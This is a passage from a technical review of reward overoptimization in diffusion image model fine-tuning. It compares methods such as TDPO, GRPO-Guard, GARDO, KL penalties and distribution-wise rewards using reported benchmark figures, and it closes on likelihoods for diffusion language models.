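2. Shift both the image and the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point and use it to update the original weights.

The reward model doesn't need retraining, but every update requires an extra gradient computation. The table shows scores on a benchmark of HPSv2 prompts, without RSA-FT on the left of each arrow and with it on the right. DRTune, another backpropagation method, computes gradients at only a tenth of the sampling steps.

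| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

(Kim and Sim's main results and their ablation disagree about the last two ImageReward figures. The table uses the ablation, which is more consistent with their text. Their main results give 0.903 for ReFL and 1.452 for DRTune.)

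RSA-FT raised the training reward as well as the held-out scores, so it did not work simply by slowing training. AlignProp improved by far the most, perhaps because its optimizer had been working poorly and smoothing fixed it. DRTune's PickScore barely changed, and shifting only the image or only the weights lowered it slightly, to 21.83.

With both ReFL and DRTune, RSA-FT raised the training reward more on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but less on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune alone lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33, and adding RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41. Kim and Sim also ran a preference study with 17 participants, which they consider too small to be conclusive. Their results suggest that steep directions in the reward contribute to overoptimization under backpropagation. They did not test RSA-FT on policy gradients, so the results don't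 show whether policy gradients avoid those directions.

### Comparing methods at the same reward

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure called cross-reward generalization, which separates speed from quality. They trained a model on one reward and plotted a different, held-out reward against it. If the held-out reward falls, or rises only slowly, as the training reward increases, the model is overoptimizing. A method with a higher curve gets better held-out scores at the same training reward, no matter how long it took to get there.

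The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three settings: on the Aesthetic Score with ImageReward held out, on HPSv2 with PickScore held out, and on PickScore with HPSv2 held out. The baselines were AlignProp and DDPO.

Their own method, TDPO, is a policy gradient that gives each denoising step its own reward:

$$\mathcal{T}(x_t, c) = \tilde R(x_0, c) - \hat R_\phi(x_t, c)$$

Here $\hat R_\phi$ is the critic, a small network that predicts the final reward from the partly denoised image. Suppose the finished image scores 6.5, and the critic predicted 6.1 at an early step and 6.4 at a step near the end. Those steps get rewards of 0.4 and 0.1. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this "temporal reward" an advantage. Steps tend to get larger rewards or penalties when the outcome is still uncertain than when the critic can already predict it.

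TDPO also updates the model once per denoising step, or 100 times per epoch, while standard DDPO updates it twice per epoch. To check whether this explained the difference, Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per epoch. This version learned faster from the same number of images but overoptimized more, with worse held-out scores at the same training reward. So update frequency may affect overoptimization even within one algorithm, although the learning rate also changed, from 0.0003 to 0.0001.

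TDPO had better held-out scores than AlignProp and both versions of DDPO in all three settings. When trained on the Aesthetic Score, it also did better on animals not among the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared images from models trained to an Aesthetic Score of about 7 (within 0.1). AlignProp's images all had the same painting style. DDPO's looked like photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO's images included both paintings and photographs and had more varied backgrounds.

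#### Resetting the critic's neurons

The most surprising result concerns the critic. Zhang and colleagues called a neuron dormant if its output was zero for all the inputs they checked, and active otherwise. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons reduce a network's ability to learn and that resetting them to random weights helps. Here the opposite happened:

| Neurons reset in the critic | Effect on overoptimization |
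|---|---|
| Active | Less |
| Dormant | More |
| All | More, but not as much as resetting only dormant neurons |

TDPO-R, the final version, resets the active neurons every 10 epochs. It had better held-out scores than TDPO with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues explain this by primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit its earliest training data. They think active neurons carry this bias, while dormant ones act as regularization.

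A simpler explanation may be that the critic had fewer working neurons, because resetting only the active ones greatly increased the share of dormant ones. If so, a smaller critic might have done just as well. The remedy applies only to methods with a critic, so it can't be used with GRPO. Resetting active neurons in the image model itself erased much of what it had learned.

A later comparison contradicts the claim that TDPO overoptimizes less. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until the Aesthetic Score was close to 6. FID measures how far the generated images are from a reference set, so lower is better. LPIPS measures how much the generated images differ from each other, so higher means more variety.

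| Method | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 95.15 | 0.601 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.793 | 63.31 | 0.643 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 |
| SGPO (their method) | 5.967 | 0.998 | 49.36 | 0.653 |

TDPO did worse than DDPO on all three held-out measures. The final rewards were similar, but the scores started at 5.514, so TDPO's gain of 0.558 was 23 per cent larger than SGPO's gain of 0.453. That difference could explain part of the gap between TDPO and SGPO, but hardly the gap between TDPO and DDPO. The base model and target score also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, and each team found its own method to be the best.

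### Does repeating the final reward invite shortcuts?

Yan and colleagues attribute reward hacking to giving every denoising step the same final reward. They argue that early steps are too noisy to affect the reward predictably and that late steps can only exaggerate details, so rewarding them all equally would encourage shortcuts.

The mathematics doesn't fully support this. DDPO's gradient formula includes the final reward at each of the 50 denoising steps because every step influences it. The model still receives that reward only once per image, so repeating it in the formula doesn't change the goal of training. It does make the updates noisier, since a step that contributed nothing gets the same credit as the step that decided the result.

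SGPO, short for Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization, divides denoising into three stages. It detects the boundaries from the noise level and from changes in how well the predicted image matches the prompt. Each stage has its own reward:

- **Early:** distance from the starting noise, to move quickly towards an image.
- **Middle:** the final reward, plus an exploration bonus for changing the predicted image in ways that improve the match with the prompt.
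- **Late:** a penalty for differences from the original model's image.

The late penalty is an anchor, much like a KL penalty, and could reduce overoptimization without any change in credit assignment. The exploration bonus also matters. When Yan and colleagues trained on PickScore, the held-out Aesthetic Score was 5.310 with the ordinary method and 5.808 with SGPO. Using an exploration bonus at every step, without separate stages, gave 5.674, so nearly three quarters of the improvement doesn't depend on treating the stages differently.

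### When clipping fails in flow models

Another explanation is that clipping doesn't always work. It is meant to stop an update once a denoising step has become much more or less likely than before, but *GRPO-Guard* shows that in flow models it can fail to limit updates towards high-scoring images.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at a step, and let $\Delta\mu$ be the old model's average result for that step minus the new one's. For a sample that the old model produced with noise $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the probability ratio $\rho_t$ is

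$$\log \rho_t = -\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \varepsilon}{s}$$

The second term is zero on average, but the first is always negative, so the ratio is usually below 1. Suppose a model has 65,536 latent values and an update moves the mean of each by 1/64 of a standard deviation. The total shift is then $\sqrt{65{,}536}/64 = 4$ standard deviations. The logarithm of the ratio has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 4, so the ratio exceeds 1 for only about 2 per cent of samples.

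For images with a positive advantage, only the clip's upper limit matters. If ratios almost never exceed it, clipping almost never limits these updates. In the Flow-GRPO run that *GRPO-Guard* examined, no samples passed the upper limit, while many fell below the lower limit at the last denoising step. The spread of the ratios also depends on the noise level, so a single clipping range can't suit every step.

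*GRPO-Guard* removes the negative term and multiplies the rest by $s$, which centres the logarithm on zero and makes its spread more even. It also reweights the steps, because gradients in Flow-GRPO were about 20 times larger at some steps than at others. The correction reduces this ratio to about 2.5.

The next table compares the two methods after equal numbers of training steps and without a KL penalty. The held-out average combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

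| Model, baseline and training reward | Training reward: baseline → corrected | Held-out average: baseline → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, OCR | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO, PickScore | 23.1 → 23.3 | 1.16 → 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO, GenEval | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.88 → 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO, OCR | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 1.02 |

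This is some of the best evidence that the algorithm matters, because the training rewards are nearly equal in each row. The correction eliminated almost all the damage from OCR training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but less than a third of the damage from GenEval training. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that correcting the clipping can't fix errors in the reward model.

However, the corrected runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the baselines used 0.0003. In an ablation on the OCR reward, correcting the average alone reduced the decline in held-out scores, which supports the proposed mechanism. The step weights from TempFlow-GRPO sped up training but caused overoptimization much earlier. The *GRPO-Guard* supplement reports that human raters who compared 100 pairs of images preferred the corrected models on both GenEval and OCR.

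### Training on preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can fail in another way. Its loss only compares the two images in a pair, so both can become more likely as long as the preferred one gains more. The extra probability has to come from images outside the pair.

*Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang et al.) looked for this in D3PO, a related method that applies the DPO loss to individual denoising steps. The model generated its own pairs of samples, and a reward function picked the winner. With all three reward functions tested, the rejected samples became steadily more likely relative to the reference model.

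Some of this rise may be harmless. The average of this log-ratio over the model's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference, which grows as training moves the model away from the reference. New samples will therefore tend to have higher ratios whether they win or lose. The experiment also doesn't show how often the same thing happens with Diffusion-DPO, which uses a fixed set of human choices.

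The evidence of harm is clearer on new prompts. Training on animal prompts with D3PO raised the Aesthetic Score on those prompts from 5.79 to 6.46. On more varied prompts, a model trained in the same way scored 5.20, below the original model's 5.28. When Wu and colleagues tripled the training from 10,000 to 30,000 samples, D3PO's training reward collapsed, which is a training failure rather than overoptimization.

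The proposed remedy, RDPO, penalizes the model when a rejected sample becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. Adding only this penalty to D3PO raised its Aesthetic Score on the animal prompts from 6.46 to 7.33. The full RDPO method scored 5.77 on the varied prompts. A very strong penalty made the model collapse.

RDPO also changes how training ranks intermediate images. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO assume that if people prefer one finished image, its noisy versions were also better at every step. This isn't always true, since a promising early layout can end in a bad picture. RDPO instead credits each step by how much it changes the predicted final reward.

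### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison of training methods needs the same reward, base model and prompts. The methods should also be compared at the same training reward, preferably at several levels, because one may be better after light training and worse after heavy training. Measuring the gain from the starting score helps, as the small differences in the SGPO comparison show.

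The sampler is easier to overlook. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods describes one line of work, CPS, that traces reward hacking to the sampler's design. *GRPO-Guard* explains that the random sampler in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO leaves too much noise in the images, which makes the reward estimates inaccurate. Two algorithms with different samplers may therefore get different scores for what would otherwise be the same image.

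For a fair comparison, each method also needs the same training and tuning budget. In the video experiments of *FewStepRL*, the runs on 48 processors generated 1.5 times as many samples per iteration as those on 32. Kim and Sim tried several perturbation sizes for RSA-FT but kept the baselines' original training schedules. The number of updates and the learning rate can change how soon a model overoptimizes, so a well-tuned new method may beat an untuned old one even if its main idea contributes nothing.

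Finally, the comparison needs one rule for choosing checkpoints and a separate measure for judging them. If researchers stop a run at its best ImageReward score, they can't use ImageReward as an independent test. Even several held-out reward models may not be enough. In the *GRPO-Guard* experiments, training Flow-GRPO on PickScore raised the held-out average by 16 per cent, yet the model drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and distorted people's bodies. Human ratings and a measure of how much the images for each prompt vary would be more likely to reveal these problems.

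## What reduced overoptimization in image models, and at what cost?

Several remedies have preserved image quality and variety while keeping most of the reward, but none has eliminated reward overoptimization in image models. These remedies usually slow training or lower the final reward, and some need extra models or data.

### Stopping early and scaling back

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the images get worse. This requires no extra computation, but it gives up any real improvements that later training would have brought, and somebody has to notice when quality peaks. Kim and colleagues used the training reward to count how many images outscored the original model's, and stopped at the earliest checkpoint where that number reached its maximum. If the model exploits the reward, however, the reward keeps rising and this rule would pick a bad checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint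 by a held-out score or human ratings is safer.

LoRA scaling removes part of the training afterwards. Clark and colleagues proposed it for DRaFT. When generating images, each layer adds only part of its LoRA correction $BA$ to the original weights $W_0$:

$$W_0x + \alpha BAx$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 (the original model) and 1 (the trained model). Jena and colleagues showed that this resembles a penalty on the weights. Near the trained weights $\theta^*$, they approximate the training loss by a bowl with curvature $H$ and add a second bowl around the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$:

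$$(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*) + \lambda\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top H(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The minimum is at $(\theta^*+\lambda\theta_{\text{ref}})/(1+\lambda)$, which is the same as setting $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ therefore halves the correction. The argument relies on training having reached a minimum, which is doubtful for a run whose reward was still rising when it ended.

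The main advantage of LoRA scaling is that a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ on one finished model, whereas a KL penalty needs a new training run for every strength. In Jena and colleagues' experiments, each run took 32 H100 GPU-hours, so testing eight strengths took 256 for a single base model and reward. But LoRA scaling restored less variety, especially on SDXL, where the images covered less of the original model's range.

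Their own method, annealed importance guidance, is the sampler that blends the predictions of the original and trained models. At noise level $t$, it uses

$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\text{ref}}(x_t) + (1-\gamma(t))\,f_\theta(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. LoRA scaling weakens the training equally at every step, while this schedule removes most of it from the early steps, where the composition forms. With PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either a KL penalty or LoRA scaling. However, the diversity measures compared the images with the original model's, which favours a sampler that begins with that model.

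Generation also becomes slower, because most steps need a prediction from both models. The method probably suits rewards for style better than rewards for layout. If training taught the model to put a cup to the left of a book, using the original model for the early steps could undo that.

### What a KL penalty costs

He et al. measured the downsides of a KL penalty by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for 2,000 steps in several ways. They did not use HPSv3 or PickScore in training. The diversity score is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

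| Training | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by the standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
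| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, the model became very good at drawing the requested objects but lost more than a quarter of its diversity, and HPSv3 fell by about 3 points. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the model maintained its quality and diversity, but GenEval reached only 0.81 in the same number of steps. The OCR reward showed the same trade-off. After 600 steps, the score was 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with one.

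A penalty can also hold back new abilities. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. The original model drew ten objects correctly 1 per cent of the time. GRPO training raised this to 9 per cent with β = 0.04, 27 per cent with β = 0.01 and 28 per cent with no penalty, while GARDO raised it to 38 per cent.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

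GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives almost identical rewards as much influence as clearly different ones:

| Rewards in the group | Standard deviation | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.801, 0.800, 0.799 | 0.0008 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.001, 0, −0.001 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.08 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |

A difference of 0.001 is probably noise in the reward model. Without division, it has one-hundredth the effect of a difference of 0.1. The problem is likely to grow during training, since more similar images tend to get more similar rewards.

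Removing the division requires no extra computation, but it helped only a little in these experiments. HPSv3 scores rose from 6.73 to 6.91 on the GenEval task and from 8.11 to 8.32 on the OCR task, still well below the original 9.70. Noise may matter less for these rewards than for preference models, because a detector's scores move in coarse steps and tiny gaps between them are rare. *Pref-GRPO* addresses the same problem by replacing scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons, which takes much more computation and works only with preference models.

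The division also weakens a KL penalty. The penalized run in the GenEval comparison did not use the division, so its penalty may have been stronger than expected from its β. This could help explain its low reward.

### How GARDO limits the penalty

GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization) is based on the idea that a penalty is useful only when the proxy reward overrates an image. When an image deserves its high score, the penalty just slows learning.

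Nobody knows the true reward, so GARDO looks for disagreement between reward models. For each image $x$ it computes

$$U(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w(\hat R_1(x)) + w(\hat R_2(x))\big]$$

where $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ outscores, $\tilde R$ is the training reward, and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Take a storefront with huge lettering on a blurred background. If it beats 95 per cent of the batch on OCR but only 20 and 30 per cent on the other two scores, $U$ is 0.70. GARDO applies the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, only to the images with the highest $U$. The share starts at 10 per cent, rises when disagreement is unusually high, and falls when it is unusually low.

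This gate can only catch tricks that the two extra models score low. Hong and colleagues found that the Aesthetic Score usually rated images with artifacts above clean ones, so a warped hand in an attractive picture could easily escape the penalty.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. The penalty then no longer pulls the model back towards the weaker original. But small changes can add up over many replacements, so the penalty limits the speed of drift more than the total distance. In the OCR run, training from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the reward from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, but they suggest that GARDO can still overoptimize in a long run.

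The third change encourages variety. GARDO multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the vision network DINOv3, so a good image with an unusual composition gets more weight than a near-copy. GARDO leaves negative advantages unchanged, so it doesn't reward images just for being unusual. On the GenEval task, this weighting raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 and HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27.

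GARDO matched the reward of unpenalized GRPO and recovered most of the lost quality, though HPSv3 stayed slightly below the original model's score. The diversity result is less certain because DINOv3 was used for both the training weights and the final measurement, so some of the gain could be specific to that network.

He et al. also added GARDO to DiffusionNFT, which trains on noised images instead of trajectories. After 400 steps, the combined method scored 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3, well above the original model's HPSv3 score of 9.70. Its diversity score was 14.57, higher than the 11.78 for DiffusionNFT alone but well below the original model's 21.84. GARDO therefore doesn't preserve diversity with every training algorithm. It also needs two additional reward models, which added little overhead here but could add much more for video.

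### Does a KL penalty prevent exploitation or only delay it?

An early experiment suggested that the KL penalty prevents exploitation. *PRDP* (2024) compares its training method, which has a built-in KL penalty, with DDPO without one. The reward was an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, and the prompts were 45 animal names. DDPO eventually produced similar images for every prompt, while PRDP's images still matched their prompts. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

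Liang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in 2026 that a KL penalty mainly delays exploitation. They agree that the penalty slows the growth of the reward, but they found similar exploits in images from runs with and without it when the rewards were similar.

A simple model of training supports them. In the replicator equation, each kind of image grows or shrinks according to its reward. With a KL penalty, the solution becomes

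$$\log\frac{\pi_t(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} = \frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\,R(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $t$ is training time and the constant is the same for all images. Without a penalty, the fraction is simply $t$. Both runs therefore pass through the same distributions at different speeds, and two models with the same average reward produce exactly the same mix of images. At β = 0.1, the penalized run needs until $t = 6.9$ to get where the other run was at $t = 5$. It can never go beyond the point that the other run reaches at $t = 10$, so even in this model the penalty does more than delay exploitation if β is large enough.

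A real network uses the same weights for every image, so training on a reward also changes things that the reward doesn't measure, such as backgrounds. A KL penalty can reverse those changes without lowering the reward. If this happens often, a model trained with the penalty should produce better images than one trained without it that reaches the same reward.

Measurements from two papers support that prediction. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty, and He and colleagues do the same for DiffusionNFT. All runs start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each cell gives the score without a penalty, then with one.

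| Method and training reward | Training reward | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.44 → 1.03 | 4.93 → 5.25 | 21.16 → 22.37 |
| Flow-GRPO, OCR | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.58 → 0.95 | 5.13 → 5.32 | 21.79 → 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT, GenEval | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 4.23 → 4.55 | 21.85 → 21.96 |

Every held-out score was higher with the penalty, although the training rewards were equal or close. These scores are stronger evidence than the comparison by Liang and colleagues, for which they describe sample images but give no scores. Their results may also differ because they switched off guidance. This makes the original model much worse, so a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original may not protect quality.

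The penalty reduced overoptimization in the DiffusionNFT runs but didn't stop it. As the penalized run's GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200, its quality scores fell, with HPSv3 dropping from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. The penalty improved quality at a given reward, but training took about three times as many steps to get close to the unpenalized score.

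Raising β doesn't always prevent overoptimization either. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that unrealistic noise textures appeared in generated videos even with a much larger KL penalty and a stable divergence. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at fixed reward and at fixed diversity. In these comparisons, a KL penalty reduced exploitation, but the paper's own method did better without one.

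### Choosing a better anchor

The NVIDIA paper argues that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent overoptimization because it averages over the trained model's own samples. If those samples are unlike anything in the original training data, the reference model's predictions for them are unreliable, which makes the penalty unreliable too.

The DDRL method uses forward KL instead, which averages over real data. It adds the ordinary denoising loss on real images or videos to the reward objective, so the model has to keep denoising those examples well while it is trained to increase reward. In theory, the best solution is the data distribution with more weight on high-reward examples.

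DDRL trains without a copy of the reference model, but it needs a supply of good data, real or generated in advance. The NVIDIA researchers used more than a million GPU-hours to test it on video models with 2 and 14 billion parameters and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an OCR reward. In double-blind votes, people preferred its outputs to those of the other methods. The practical version drops the coefficient on the denoising loss and a transformation of the reward that appears in the theory, so the theoretical result doesn't strictly describe the models that people judged.

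Zhu and colleagues still anchor training to a model, but they choose a stronger one. Training without guidance usually compares the model with the unguided original, which draws worse pictures than users normally see. They compare it with the guided original instead. They also multiply the penalty by the image's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so poor images can change quickly while images that already score well stay closer to the original model.

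Their training objective, centered reward distillation, gives each image a target probability. Like DPO, it starts from the tilted distribution, where an image's reward is β times its log-probability ratio plus an unknown constant for the prompt. Subtracting the average over images for the same prompt removes the constant:

$$\tilde R(x_i) - \text{mean}(\tilde R) = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)} - \text{mean}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}\right)\right]$$

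Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model. Training makes the two sides as equal as possible, using denoising errors to estimate the probabilities. If β is 0.1 and an image's reward is 0.3 above average, its log-ratio should be 3 above average. Once the log-ratio reaches that value, the objective stops making the image more likely, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would continue.

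The target moves as $p_{\text{old}}$ catches up with the model, so the model can still exploit the reward. When Zhu and colleagues made $p_{\text{old}}$ catch up quickly, training on the OCR reward sped up, but the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. The table compares their main results with those of other methods.

| Training reward and method | Training reward | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
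|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.253 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.274 |
| GenEval, centered reward distillation | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.284 |
| OCR, DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 | 0.196 |
| OCR, Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| OCR, centered reward distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

On the OCR reward, the method was 0.05 less accurate than DiffusionNFT but avoided a severe loss of quality. Its results are similar to those of the older Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. Its clearest advantage over Flow-GRPO is speed, since Zhu and colleagues report that it converges much faster. Their comparison doesn't include a diversity score.

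### Correcting and combining rewards

A more accurate reward would give the model fewer errors to exploit. ArtifactReward improved realism by penalizing visible flaws, and Kim and Sim raised held-out scores by smoothing the reward's gradient. Per-step rewards keep the same final score but change which denoising steps get credit for it.

TextNorm, the corrected reward from Kim and colleagues, uses wrong prompts to check how confident the reward model is. For "two dogs", a language model or a simple rule supplies alternatives such as "three dogs". The corrected reward is

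$$\frac{e^{r(c_0,x)/\tau}}{e^{r(c_0,x)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(c_j,x)/\tau}}$$

where $r(c_0,x)$ is the image's score for the real prompt, the $c_j$ are the wrong prompts, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences matter. With one wrong prompt and $\tau = 0.1$, scores of 1.2 for "two dogs" and 1.1 for "three dogs" give a corrected reward of 0.73. If "three dogs" scores only 0.7, the reward rises to 0.99.

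The formula removes one common exploit. If brighter colours raise the score by the same amount for every prompt, the increase cancels out of the corrected reward. But the same happens with a real improvement in quality, such as better lighting, which may be another reason why training on TextNorm with DDPO lowered image quality. When Kim and colleagues used a weaker method, fine-tuning the model on its own best-scoring images, the images matched their prompts better without a clear loss of quality.

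They also combined two reward models, ImageReward and PickScore, by averaging the corrected scores and, for some prompts, subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{mean}(r_1, r_2) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1, r_2)$$

At $\lambda = 1$, two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.5, while scores of 1 and 0 combine to only 0.25. On the TIA2 benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Adding well-chosen wrong prompts raised it to 0.780, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.822. Random wrong prompts lowered it to 0.641, so the choice of prompts matters. Every image needs a score from each reward model for each wrong prompt, which adds computation. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share.

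Another option is to train on several different rewards at once. Liang and colleagues found that adding the preference reward HPSv2.1 to GenEval brought back richer backgrounds and delayed exploitation. In long runs, the model still came to rely on shortcuts, so they also recommend early stopping.

Combining rewards slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations, their method scored 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone but 0.924 when trained on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP together. GRPO fell much further, from 0.962 to 0.771. He et al. likewise found that adding the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward to an OCR reward slowed learning on OCR considerably. Once a reward is used in training, it also can no longer serve as an independent check on quality.

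### Scoring a batch instead of an image

All these rewards still judge images one at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, instead reward a whole set of images for resembling a set of real ones. They use FID, which compares the average and the spread of image features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

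Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the generated and real images, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are their covariances. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the real images, a model that always produces the same image, with a feature value of 0, gets an FID of 1 instead of 0. The lack of variety worsens the score even if that one image is perfect.

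FID normally takes about 50,000 images to compute, far too many for every update. Li and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 5,000 generated images and estimate the effect of small changes to it:

1. Replace 50 images in the pool with new ones of the same classes.
2. Compute the FID of the changed pool.
3. Give all 50 new images the negative of that FID as their reward.
4. Repeat with other groups of 50, and train on the groups that did best.

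They regenerate the pool every 10 steps so that it reflects the current model. On SiT, a model that generates images from ImageNet classes, the batch method lowered FID from 8.30 to 5.77 in about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. A version trained on ImageReward, which scores images individually, ended with an FID of 34.26, and its images had little variety and strange rainbow patterns. FID was the training reward for the batch method, so the lower FID alone is weak evidence of better images. But a related distance based on DINOv2 features, which was not used in training, also fell from 230 to 165.

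Training used random sampling steps, and the gains nearly vanished with the deterministic sampler that people normally use. To avoid this mismatch, Li and colleagues also used the batch reward to choose how to average saved versions of another model, EDM2, with deterministic sampling throughout. This lowered FID only from 3.74 to 3.52 on the smallest EDM2 model and from 2.57 to 2.52 on a larger one.

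A batch reward also needs a suitable set of real images. ImageNet provides one for each of its 1,000 classes, but most text prompts have no such set. Even with ImageNet, a balanced pool of 5,000 images has only five per class, so FID mostly measures variety across classes and could miss some repetition within one. Matching real images is also a different goal from matching human preferences. If people want pictures that are better than the average photograph in the dataset, this reward doesn't encourage the model to produce them.

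## How is a diffusion language model trained on rewards or preferences?

GRPO and DPO both change the probability a model assigns to an output. An image diffusion model can compute that probability one denoising step at a time, but a masked diffusion language model can't easily do this for text, so most research on reward training is about finding a good substitute for the probability.

### The probability that GRPO and DPO need

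If a model fills its blanks one at a time in a random order, the probability of a text is an average over all the orders. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, write it as

$$p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\prod_{d=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_{\sigma_d} \mid x_{\sigma_1},\dots,x_{\sigma_{d-1}})\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens, $\sigma$ is an order and $\sigma_d$ is the position that the model fills at step $d$. The prompt is always visible, so the formula leaves it out.

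Suppose the prompt asks where a couple lives, and the answer is "In San Francisco.", which has four tokens including the full stop. An accurate denoiser gives "In" a probability of 0.8 and the full stop 0.9, whatever else is visible. The city is equally likely to be San Francisco or Los Angeles, so "San" and "Francisco" each have a probability of 0.5 while both are blank, and 1 once the other is filled in. If the denoiser fills in one token at a time, the answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.36 in any order.

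A real denoiser is less consistent, so different orders give different products, and computing the exact average requires the products for all orders. Four tokens have 24 orders, which pass through 15 different partly masked texts. Each text takes one call to the denoiser. For 100 tokens, the number of calls is about $10^{30}$.

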